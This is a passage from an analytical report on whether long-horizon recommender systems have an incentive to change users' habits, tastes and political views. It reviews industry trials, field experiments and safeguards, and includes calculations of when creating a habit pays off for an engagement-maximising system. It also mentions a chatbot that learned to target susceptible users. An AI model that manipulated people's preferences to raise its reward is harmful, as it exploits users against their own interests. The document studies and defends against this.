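The paper supports the spokesman's account of the correction. In the live test, the share of proposed videos from outside the control system's top ranks nearly tripled. But the system also uses the sum of later rewards, which favours recommendations that lead users into states where they watch more, as Chen's remark suggests.

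It is less clear that the remark was about changing what people want. "State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, and a user enters a new state just by watching something unfamiliar. With a horizon of 4 to 10 hours, the system also gets no direct credit for changes that take weeks. The tests reported viewing time and videos viewed, so they can't show whether the system made anyone's views more extreme.

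### Long horizons against short ones

Two other sets of trials come much closer to isolating the effect of planning ahead. In one, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage. Pantea later used the same method in simulation. A slate is a set of items that the user sees together. With even a modest catalogue there are far too many possible slates to learn a value for each, so SlateQ values the items separately and combines them:

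Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q(s, i)

Here P(i | s, A) is the probability that a user in state s chooses item i from slate A, and Q(s, i) is the expected long-term engagement if she does. If three videos have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and long-term values of 10, 20 and 5 minutes, the slate has an expected long-term value of 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 minutes.

The model's training target is the engagement that followed a click plus the discounted value of the slate on the user's next homepage visit. If the user watched for 6 minutes, the next slate's value is 12 and the discount is 0.9, the target is 6 + 0.9 × 12, or 16.8. A myopic system's target would be 6. The method assumes that only the chosen item affects what happens next, so it doesn't account for the effects of titles and thumbnails that people see but don't click.

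Visits can be minutes or weeks apart, so Ie and colleagues discount by time instead of by step. A reward at time t₂ has a weight of γ^((t₂−t₁)/c) relative to one at t₁, where c sets the time scale. With invented values of γ = 0.9 and c = 1 day, a visit one hour later has a weight of 0.996 and one a week later has a weight of 0.48. Unlike discounting by step, this has the side effect of giving a recommendation a higher score if it brings the user back sooner, even if she watches no more when she returns.

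The trial lasted three weeks. The control was YouTube's production ranker, which optimised immediate engagement. The new ranker had the same network structure and inputs but predicted long-term engagement. Its users had significantly more engagement time per session, but the size of the increase appears only in a graph. The objective in the live experiment covered successive homepage visits over up to N days, although Maystre and colleagues describe this work as optimising a single viewing session. Ie and colleagues don't state N, γ or c for the experiment, so its effective horizon is unknown.

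The other set comes from Spotify, where Maystre and colleagues' podcast recommender looks furthest ahead. For a show the listener has never tried, the system multiplies two predictions:

score = P(she listens now) × (1 + expected number of days she returns to the show within 60 days)

Suppose a user is predicted to try a celebrity interview show with probability 0.10 and then return to it on 2 days. She is predicted to try a history show with probability 0.05 and then return to it on 11 days. The interview show scores 0.3 and the history show scores 0.6, so the system recommends the history show. The control used only the predicted probability of trying a show, so it would have recommended the interview show.

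In the first trial, the Spotify app showed each user one recommendation on its home screen during a single week, and the researchers tracked users' listening for 60 days. For 63% of users, the policies being tested would not all have picked the same show. Among these users, the long-term system reduced the number who tried the recommended show but increased the time spent on it by 81%. The median rose by a similar amount, so a few heavy listeners don't explain the increase. A nine-week trial then applied the method to a whole row of recommendations. Maystre and colleagues found that, by week 8, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher than in the control group, and the number of users who had found at least one show they stuck with was 5.4% higher.

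Spotify's value estimate can reward only some kinds of influence. It counts only later listening to the recommended show, and it assumes that a recommendation doesn't affect whether the user keeps her account. A show that changed her outlook so that she kept coming back to it would get credit for that listening, but a show that made her a keen listener of true crime would get no credit for the other true-crime podcasts she went on to play. Designers can therefore use a long horizon without rewarding every long-term change in a person, by choosing which later behaviour counts.

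| System | Reward | One step | Horizon | Control | Trial | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | activity, minus a penalty for sending | one candidate notification | not stated | predictor of clicks and interactions | not stated | "significant", no figure |
| YouTube, REINFORCE | user activity, with 0 for videos not clicked | one recommendation | 4–10 hours | earlier versions with the same reward | several days each | up to 0.85% more viewing time |
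| YouTube, SlateQ | engagement | one homepage visit | up to N days, N not stated | myopic ranker | 3 weeks | more engaged sessions, in a graph only |
| Kuaishou | shorter time to return, plus watch time and interactions | one request for six videos | about 20 sessions | search for ranking weights | over 100 days | 0.45% more app openings |
| Spotify, single recommendation | days with the recommended show | one day | 60 days | chance of an immediate listen | 1 week, then 60 days of follow-up | 81% more time with the show |
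| Spotify, row of recommendations | days with the recommended show | one day | 60 days | chance of an immediate listen | 9 weeks | 1.7% more podcast listening in week 8 |

### Newer systems

All of these trials took place before 2025, so they don't establish what the platforms run in 2026. In the latest account, a version dated July 2024, Spotify reports that the method was by then powering recommendations for hundreds of millions of users.

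Generative recommenders have since made reinforcement learning more common without making horizons longer. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* describes the usual set-up, in which the model is rewarded for matching the next item in the log and the reward does not depend on anything the user does afterwards.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trains a recommender on the return from a whole session, again from logs alone. It multiplies the ratios for several consecutive steps instead of using a single ratio. In Maria's case, a logged sequence in which episode two followed episode one would get an extra weight of 0.8/0.1, or 8, for the follow-up. The recommender could then learn the value of opening with episode one without waiting for new logs. Better corrections of this kind help a platform plan useful sequences,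 but they also remove one obstacle to learning manipulative ones.

### Where the extra engagement comes from

None of these trials measured whether users' preferences changed. The papers report measures such as clicks, minutes spent and return visits, and they describe no surveys of what users wanted before and after the trial. An increase in long-term engagement could have at least four causes, which would produce different results if the platform later gave both groups the same recommender.

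| Source | What raises engagement | What would happen under a shared recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Better matching | The system finds items that suit tastes the user already has. | The difference soon disappears. |
| Exploration | The system learns more about the user by trying new things. | The difference lasts as long as the shared recommender can use those records. |
| Habit | The user returns to a show or an app out of routine. | She keeps returning for a while without any prompting. |
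| Preference change | The user comes to want different things. | She chooses differently from the same options. |

The trials provide some evidence on the first three. YouTube's 0.07% gain appeared among the 5% of users who received somewhat random recommendations, and the model making those recommendations was trained partly on their responses. In an earlier test, the randomness alone had made no significant difference to viewing time, so the gain probably came from what the model learned. Spotify has the best evidence that recommendations create new behaviour. It withheld promotions from some users who would otherwise have seen them, and these users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected show. The recommendation therefore caused most of the discoveries. The listening that followed could reflect matching as much as habit, because a listener may return to a history podcast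 every week because she has always liked history.

We also can't tell from the timing of the gains whether users changed. Spotify's gains took many weeks to build up, and Kuaishou's rose slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100. Gradual changes in users could produce this pattern, but so could a system that improves as it keeps retraining, which is how Gauci and colleagues explain Facebook's rising curve. At Spotify, each week also adds new discoveries to those of earlier weeks, so total listening would grow even if nobody's tastes changed.

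Switching everyone to a shared recommender would remove the difference between the feeds but not the differences between the people. Even then, habit would not be fully separated from preference. To separate them, a platform would have to ask people what they want or offer them choices outside their routine. A company that aims for engagement has little reason to do this, because all four sources are equally valuable to it.

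### Selection through A/B tests

A platform that never trains a recommender on delayed rewards can still end up with one that influences people. When the platform tests several versions and keeps the one with the most engagement, it selects among them much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

Suppose a platform compares two new myopic rankers with its current one. Version A predicts clicks slightly better. Version B, by an accident of its training data, shows casual users more of the hook content from the earlier illustration. The numbers are invented.

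| Version | Engagement in week 1 | Engagement in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 100 |
| A | 101 | 101 |
| B | 99 | 103 |

The platform launches A if it decides after one week, but B if it waits eight weeks, because B loses some clicks at first and then gains more from the habits it creates. Nobody trained B to do this, and its code contains no discount factor. The engineers see that B won, but not that it won by changing users' habits.

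Two common practices make this possible. First, an A/B test usually keeps each user in the same group throughout, as Spotify's nine-week trial did, so a version benefits from the changes it causes in its own users. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues proposed, breaks this link between a version and the users it has changed. Second, platforms have good reasons to run long tests. Maystre and colleagues warn that early measurements can severely underestimate the value of a long-term policy, and this applies to version B as much as to a policy that helps people find podcasts they love.

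Companies use live engagement to choose individual settings as well as whole systems. Cai and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it outperformed other values. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues compared values of K over five days and found that loosening the cap on the ratios reduced viewing time by 0.52%. Each comparison favours the setting that gets people to watch or return more during the test, whatever the reason.

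Selection of this kind is probably much weaker than in the simulations. Engineers compare a handful of versions rather than a large population, and they usually know what they have changed and why. An influence on users that adds less than the test can detect will be kept only by chance. But tests on the largest platforms can detect very small effects. A version that raised Kuaishou's daily users by 0.1% through compulsive use would count as a significant improvement, and engineers could not tell from the metrics whether the gain came from compulsive use or from better videos.

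## Studies of people: how far recommendations change habits, tastes and opinions

The incentive to influence users matters in practice only if recommendations can change people enough to make up for the clicks lost at the start. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences actually occurs. Experiments on real people have measured some of this influence, most directly on habits.

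### Learning to ignore advertisements

People gradually pay less attention to all advertisements if they keep seeing poor ones, and more if they keep seeing good ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured both changes on Google's search page and called them ads blindness and ads sightedness.

A new way of choosing ads changes clicks immediately, because the ads are better or worse, and then over the following weeks, as users become more or less willing to click on any ad. The slower effect is hard to measure because the immediate one is often much larger and varies with the season and with updates to the rest of the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove the immediate effect with a statistical model, so they divided the experiment into three periods instead.

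1. Both groups get the existing ads, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group keeps the existing ads and the other gets the new ones. Each browser stays in its group throughout, so its user has time to learn.
3. Both groups get the existing ads again.

In the last period the two groups see the same ads, so any difference in clicks must come from what users learned earlier. In an invented example, users at first click on 10 in every 100 existing ads but only 8 in every 100 new ones. If the users who had the new ads then click on 9.5 in every 100 existing ads in the last period, they have become 5% less willing to click, and most of the original gap came from the ads themselves.

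This design can measure learning only after the trial ends. To track learning during the trial, Google also showed the new ads to a different random set of browsers each day. Those browsers almost always got the existing ads on all other days. With the same invented numbers, the newly exposed users would click on about 8.4 of every 100 new ads and the long-exposed users on 8. The difference again measures learning.

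Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and stayed there, roughly along the curve

L(t) = L∞ (1 − e^(−λt))

where L(t) is the change after time t, L∞ is the final change and λ is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten cases. The main cause was quality. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, measure quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page behind it was.

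The effects were large enough that in 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to include the long-term effect of showing each ad. On smartphones, where users had changed a lot, it cut the number of ads by about half over two years. Google gave up some immediate ad clicks to keep people willing to click later, which is the kind of investment in users that the theory describes, though users probably welcomed it. The measurements are averages over the whole population, so they don't show whether everyone changed a little or a few people changed a lot.

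### Habits of use

Social media use also forms habits. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and installed an app on their phones that recorded screen time. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. If use is partly a habit, people who cut back should want to use less even after the payments end.

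| Period | Difference from the control group, minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with the bonus | −56 (39%) |
| Next three weeks | −19 |
| Three weeks after that | −12 |

For every 100 minutes of phone use that people gave up while the bonus lasted, they used their phones for about 55 fewer minutes over the following six weeks. If habits form as easily as they fade, an extra 100 minutes today would add about 55 minutes over the next six weeks. The experiment doesn't test this, because it only paid people to use their phones less.

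People also did little to protect themselves. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it started, and they correctly predicted that its effect would continue after the payments ended. Yet they hardly cut back early, which would have made the paid weeks easier. Their early response was only 12% of what the economic model predicts for people who take their habits fully into account. A recommender that built a habit would not need to hide it from such users, since they could foresee the habit and still fail to act on it.

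Another randomly assigned treatment let people set daily time limits that they mostly couldn't override immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, which suggests that people were using the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott and colleagues call the combination of habit and weak self-control digital addiction. In their model, removing the self-control problem would cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use before the experiment, because using the apps less today also weakens tomorrow's habit.

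The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how habits decay and how demand responds. The participants were volunteers, and the pandemic had just begun. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) restate the figure as about a third in a policy brief. The experiment doesn't show how much of that third comes from recommendations, because neither treatment changed anyone's feed.

It does suggest that use creates the habit, so a myopic recommender can build one without planning to, as in the simulations of compulsive use. A long-horizon recommender would behave differently only when it had to choose between more minutes of use now and a stronger habit later. The hook content in the illustration of casual and habitual users required that choice, but no one has measured how often real content does.

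### Displayed ratings and stated tastes

The best-known evidence on tastes comes from laboratory experiments. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people the rating a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give a television programme, then had them watch the programme and rate it straight afterwards. The researchers had raised some of the predictions and lowered others, and people's ratings shifted in the same direction. In a further experiment, they showed each person predictions altered by different amounts, and the effect grew in proportion to the alteration.

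The effect was weaker when people had reason to doubt the system, so they weren't simply copying the number they had just seen. But it is hard to tell whether the high number made the programme more enjoyable or only changed how people scored their enjoyment. People also gave their ratings immediately after viewing, so the experiments can't show whether their taste in television had changed a week later.

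The distinction may not affect how a recommender works. If it predicts four stars and the viewer, influenced by the prediction, gives four stars, the system counts the prediction as accurate and treats the rating as evidence that she likes such programmes. Its later predictions are then based partly on ratings it influenced.

### A reminder to go to sleep

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps shows how a system can create lasting changes in behaviour without any clear change in the users themselves. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign meant to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed.

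The app raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. It stopped once one had appeared in a user's feed, so each user got at most one boosted video. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 others for eight more weeks. About 18% of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the other group.

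The boosted group used the app more, not less.

| Increase over the control group | Campaign week | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | 14.75% | 3.6% to 6.9%, still present in week 8 |
| Total use | 2.18% | 0.8% to 1.0% in weeks 1 to 6, then no measurable difference |

These averages cover everyone in the group, including the large majority who never saw a reminder. If the boost affected night use only by getting more people to see a reminder, night use rose by about 93% among those who saw one because of the boost. That is a large effect for one video of under thirty seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day.

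Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new evidence about users' tastes. If an app rarely shows a person celebrity videos, it gets little evidence of whether she likes them, so it has no reason to show her more. The campaign forced one into her feed, and when she watched it, the recommender changed what it showed her afterwards.

The later feeds partly fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the boosted group got relatively more videos about games, anime and sport, and fewer about books, cars and farming. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already watched before the campaign. But the shifts were small. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and celebrity videos from 2.03% to about 2.04%. It isn't obvious how changes this small could keep people up at night for two months.

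The other part of the evidence concerns what people did with their recommendations. The number of videos played in a category is

played = recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

The last term rose in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. If only the mix of categories had changed, the term would have stayed the same. Luo and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the recommender also got better at picking videos within each category. Users might instead have become keener to watch whatever the app showed them. Luo and colleagues say they can't fully exclude this, but they point out that the same users didn't watch more live streams, which the campaign's ranking system doesn't control.

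They also compared users by how many celebrity videos they had been getting before the campaign. The increase in such videos was largest for users who had been getting a moderate number, as the theory predicts if the system was least sure about those users. However, none of the reported differences between the groups is statistically significant, so the comparison adds little support for the theory.

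A changed routine could also explain some of the results. Luo and colleagues reject habit as the main cause because a habit should repeat old viewing patterns rather than rearrange the feed. But someone who gets used to staying up later will watch more at hours when people may prefer games and anime, which would change her feed's average mix. Night use stayed higher even after the difference in total use had disappeared, as it would if users were going to bed later. Nobody surveyed the users, so the experiment can't show how much they themselves changed.

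### When the system has learned and the user has not

Suppose Maria has always liked a certain comedian, but the video app has never shown her his clips. A campaign puts one in her feed. She watches it to the end, the app starts to show her more, and a month later she is spending an extra ten minutes a day on the app. Her behaviour has changed and the change has lasted, but she likes what she liked before. In the causal diagram from earlier, the effect runs through her record, S, and not through her preferences, θ.

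Engagement data look the same whether or not a platform is changing its users, which makes it hard for anyone to show that it is, and for the platform to show that it isn't.

It also limits Google's method. In the last period of that design, both groups get the same system again, but on a personalised feed it can still show them different things because it has different records of them. Maria would keep getting the comedian, and the experimenters would count her extra ten minutes as something she had learned. The daily version has the same fault, since the newcomers have a different record from the long-exposed users. Search ads may be less affected than a feed, because they depend heavily on what the person has just typed.

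Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that the daily comparison gives a biased estimate of user learning when a system personalises, and they propose experiments that vary the personalisation as well as the treatment. A simple experiment along these lines would hide data from the campaign week from the recommender for some of the people in the campaign. With invented numbers for minutes of use on the first day afterwards, the results might look like this.

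| Person | Recommender uses the campaign week's records | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the campaign | yes | 60 |
| Saw the campaign | no | 52 |
| Did not see it | not applicable | 50 |

Of the ten extra minutes, two are due to the people and eight to the recommender. The comparison works best on the first day. After a few weeks of different feeds, the people may have changed in response to what the system learned, which makes the two causes harder to separate.

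Even a clean result would not show whether people had formed a new preference or just a new habit unless researchers also asked them what they want, as those who study political opinion do.

### Political opinions

The largest earlier experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Over three months these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, their views on issues and their dislike of the other party didn't change significantly.

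In an experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the posts that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months. Users therefore saw more posts from the other side, but eight measures of their attitudes showed no detectable effect. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, every article from the opposing side made a partisan more partisan on average. If real users responded that strongly, the extra opposing posts would probably have made a visible difference.

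Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos and recommendations, and made the recommendations more balanced or more slanted. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slant affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their policy views. The exposure was short, and Liu and colleagues warn that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size.

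Experiments on X have found that the feed can affect users' political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 1,256 participants who used a browser extension that reordered their feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to identify posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved those posts up for some participants and down for others. After ten days, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more felt colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

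*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of these experiments. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

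People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and took somewhat more conservative positions on issues such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. They didn't change their party or come to dislike the other side more. People who switched away from the ranked feed showed no comparable change.

The accounts people follow seem to explain this. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, so the activists' posts kept appearing there. The list of followed accounts is a set of choices that users made under one system and kept under the next, separate from both their state of mind and anything the recommender has inferred about them.

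This makes the older null results less reassuring. Guess and colleagues switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram for people who had mostly used it for years. On X, switching the algorithm on had an effect, but switching it off did not. If Facebook worked the same way, an experiment that only removed the ranking would miss any effect the ranking had already had. Alternatively, Facebook and Instagram may have had less effect than X because their content and ranking systems were different.

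The results conflict less than the headlines about them. Liu and colleagues looked for changes in policy views after brief exposure, while Gauthier and colleagues studied exposure over seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility and then measured participants' hostility, a design about as likely as any to find an effect. Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can modestly shift some political attitudes within weeks, but that making recommendations more balanced or more slanted is often not enough to do so.

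### From average effects to one user

All these experiments compare fixed rules for changing a feed. Each rule applied to everyone in a group for the whole trial, and none had been trained to change opinions. A long-horizon recommender could try one set of recommendations on one person, observe her response for months and try others if the first set failed. Such a system might therefore have effects even where these experiments found none. The experiments that did find effects don't show that any platform has learned to influence its users this way.

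A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a susceptible minority, like the one Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target. If a feed moved 2% of real users by 20 points on the scale Piccardi and colleagues used, the average would move by 0.4 points, a fifth of the effect they found. A study of their size would almost certainly miss this change, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users might detect it, especially if it looked at engagement in the affected group alone.

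None of the experiments measures the chance that one recommendation changes one person, which is p in the illustration. The bonus experiment paid people, and the feed experiments changed thousands of posts at once. The sleep campaign isolated a single video, but we can't separate the person's response from the recommender's in its results. For the same reason, we don't yet know whether a single opposing article raises later clicks by the 2.6% that made polarisation worthwhile in the earlier example.

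The findings are more useful for judging how long changes in behavior last. Effects on use lasted for at least six weeks after Allcott and colleagues' bonus and eight weeks after the sleep campaign, though they shrank over time. A feed that makes 400 recommendations a day would make 8,400 during a habit that lasts three weeks on average. With the payoffs from the illustration and almost no discounting, trying to create such a habit would raise the expected total payoff if each attempt had a better than about 1 in 5,600 chance of success. This calculation doesn't estimate the actual chance.

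To get that gain, a recommender would need a horizon of thousands of recommendations and enough data to detect an effect that occurs once in thousands of attempts. With a horizon of ten recommendations, it would have to succeed about one time in six, and these experiments give no evidence that a single recommendation changes people that often.

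## Field tests: rewards and user controls that limit the incentive

No platform knows exactly how strongly its feed changes people, but some safeguards don't require that knowledge. A platform can reward its recommender for something other than engagement, limit how often it repeats items or sends prompts, restrict the recommender's access to user data, or give users more control. Companies and researchers have tried some of these measures on real users, but most tests measured satisfaction or engagement rather than changes in what users wanted.

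### Turning a few survey answers into a reward

A platform can use surveys to learn whether people were glad they watched something, but very few people answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video app that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Viewers can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain", but fewer than 2% of those asked tap anything. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers, and someone who watched 400 videos a day would answer less than once every 25 days on average.

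The usual remedy is to predict the missing answers.

1. Collect the views on which people answered, along with other information, such as how long they watched and whether they shared the video.
2. Train a model to predict the answer from that information.
3. Apply the model to every view, and use the predicted probability of "satisfied" as the reward.

If 70% of the people who answered after finishing a certain kind of documentary were satisfied, every similar view without an answer earns 0.7.

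People who answer surveys may differ from people who don't. If keen users answer 2% of surveys and bored users 0.5%, the platform can count each bored user's answer four times as much. This weighting doesn't correct for people who never receive a survey. The app shows one only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the surveys provide little information about videos that people skip immediately.

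The signals used to make the prediction matter too. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes a bot that asked users whether it had solved their problem, but users mostly ignored the question. Its developers predicted the missing answers from signs such as a click on "None of the above". They warn against basing the prediction on requests for a human agent, which predict dissatisfaction well but probably result from it. A bot rewarded on such a prediction could raise its reward by making the human agent harder to reach. Session length would create a similar problem for a feed, because a satisfaction model that relied on it would again reward long sessions.

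Li and colleagues skip the separate prediction model and train the ranker on the answers as they arrive. The main part of their network learns from behaviour, such as watch time. A smaller part learns only from the answers, and ranks videos that satisfied people above videos that did not. Neither part's training can alter the other's parameters, which keeps the enormous volume of behavioural data from drowning out the answers. For a satisfying video x⁺ and an unsatisfying one x⁻, training also reduces

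−log σ( β [ log(π(x⁺)/π_ref(x⁺)) − log(π(x⁻)/π_ref(x⁻)) ] )

where π is the main part's score, π_ref is the smaller part's score, β is 0.1 and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the main part favours the satisfying video more strongly, relative to the smaller part.

A seven-day A/B test in two settings within the app gave these changes from the existing ranker.

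| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The platform gave up no engagement in exchange for satisfaction, possibly because the two often agree. People who tapped "satisfied" also engaged with the video more than usual, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the survey works. But the more closely the two agree, the less the survey can correct for relying on engagement. The new ranker also had extra network components, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the survey answers. A week is also too short to find out whether users changed.

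### Clicks and stated preferences on Twitter

Satisfaction and engagement are less closely aligned for political content. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected tweets from the home pages of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, including on whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter.

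| Tweets chosen by engagement, compared with the most recent tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Wanted by the reader, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted by the reader, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's A/B tests found that its engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But users wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones a chronological list would have shown them.

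The researchers then built a third list by scoring each of a reader's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the top ten. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before, and the list's effect on how readers felt about either side was not significantly different. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side.

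This exploratory analysis re-ranked a small pool of tweets, half of which came from the engagement-based ranking, and nobody used the new list as a feed. The study therefore can't show how much engagement Twitter would have lost, or whether people would have wanted the same tweets after months of seeing what they had asked for.

The wording of the question also matters. "Are you satisfied with this video?" is about what the user just watched, while "Do you want to see tweets like this?" is about what they want from the feed in future. Maria might say she is satisfied with every episode of her true-crime series and still say she doesn't want to see more like it.

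### When a changed user gives the answers

A survey reward removes the incentive to create a habit only if people with the habit report that they don't like it. Suppose the recommender in the earlier illustration gets a reward of 1 for every view that satisfies the user, instead of for every click. Matched content satisfies either kind of user with probability 0.4. Hook content satisfies a casual user with probability 0.1 and makes her habitual with probability 0.1. The table shows how far ahead the recommender must plan before hook content earns more reward than matched content, depending on how habitual users feel about hook content.

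| Probability that hook content satisfies a habitual user | Gain per later recommendation | Horizon at which creating the habit pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | never |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 31 recommendations |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 16 recommendations |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 7 recommendations |

If habitual users regret what they watch, the survey protects casual users at every horizon. If the habit also makes people more satisfied with the content, the incentive is stronger than it was with clicks. Influenced Bob, who likes conspiracy theories, would tap "satisfied" under every one. As with the final-reward objective, the ratings come from users whose preferences the system has already changed.

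A platform can avoid this by crediting each answer only to the recommendation it concerns, as Li and colleagues do. Surveys keep their advantage over clicks, because a user who regrets a clickbait video can say so in the survey immediately. But the platform could still choose between rankers by comparing satisfaction in long A/B tests, which would favour a ranker that had made its users easier to please.

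### Fewer notifications and advertisements

Platforms can also limit how often they interrupt people. In a test described in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Meta's analytics team sent some Facebook users only a few notifications. Their use fell at first, but the team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end of the year the people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others.

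The short-term loss reversed, but only because someone decided to wait. The change would have looked like a failure in a test of a few weeks, just as version B is rejected after a one-week test in the earlier example of selection through A/B tests.

People used Facebook more when they received fewer notifications. The team attributes the increase to people opening Facebook without a prompt, perhaps because they enjoyed it more or had formed a stronger habit. Facebook's Q-learning notification system could in principle also learn to increase use by sending fewer notifications. That would suit users who want fewer interruptions, but not those who want to spend less time on Facebook.

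The experiments behind Google's large cut in smartphone advertisements measured people's willingness to click, which only partly determines the financial result. If a company halves the number of advertisements, total clicks stay the same only if people click on each remaining one twice as often.

### Limits on repetition

An exposure cap limits how often a feed may show one kind of content. In the illustration with clicks, suppose the app may show hook content only at every tenth recommendation. Each attempt on a casual user still loses 0.3 expected clicks, but a habitual user now provides the extra 0.2 clicks only once in ten recommendations. The threshold becomes

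γ¹⁰ > 3/(3 + 2p)

With p = 0.1, γ must exceed about 0.9936, so the recommender needs a horizon of about 155 recommendations instead of 16. A system with γ = 0.99 would no longer have an incentive to create the habit. The cap achieves this without a model of how habits form, but someone has to sort the content into kinds.

The cap disadvantages users who already like the content. It reduces a habitual user's average clicks from 6 to 4.2 per ten recommendations. The loss is the same even if she picked up the interest from a friend and is happy with it.

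A softer version lowers an item's score as the user sees more of the same. In Zhan (2026), in *CALMRec*, the recommender keeps a running record of what it has shown, whether or not the user clicked:

Eₜ = λEₜ₋₁ + (1−λ)xₜ

where xₜ describes the content of the present page. With λ = 0.9, ten pages that contain nothing but dieting videos raise the record for dieting from 0 to 0.65, and ten pages without any reduce it to 0.23. The ranking score subtracts a penalty that grows with this record.

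The recommender also gives less weight to interests that its own choices may have produced. If the old policy showed dieting videos ten times as often as some reference policy would have, each response to a dieting video counts a tenth as much towards the user's long-term profile. This makes the system less likely to treat the effects of repeated exposure as a lasting preference. The incentive to change the user remains, because the score still includes predicted future reward.

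Zhan tested the whole system on simulated users, where it achieved 6.1% to 7.6% more long-term value than the best alternative. These users are assumed to tire of repeated topics, so the result can't show whether real users would benefit. It also doesn't separate the effect of the repetition penalty from that of the system's other features.

### Limits on what the recommender can see

Restricting the data that a policy may use makes it harder to single out susceptible people. Suppose hook content gives 2% of casual users the habit at the first showing and never affects anyone else. If the recommender can tell who the 2% are, showing them the content raises total expected clicks once the horizon passes 2.5 recommendations. If it can't, it loses 0.3 expected clicks on each of the fifty people it must try, on average, to convert one, so showing the content once to everyone raises the total only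 when the horizon is longer than about 76 recommendations.

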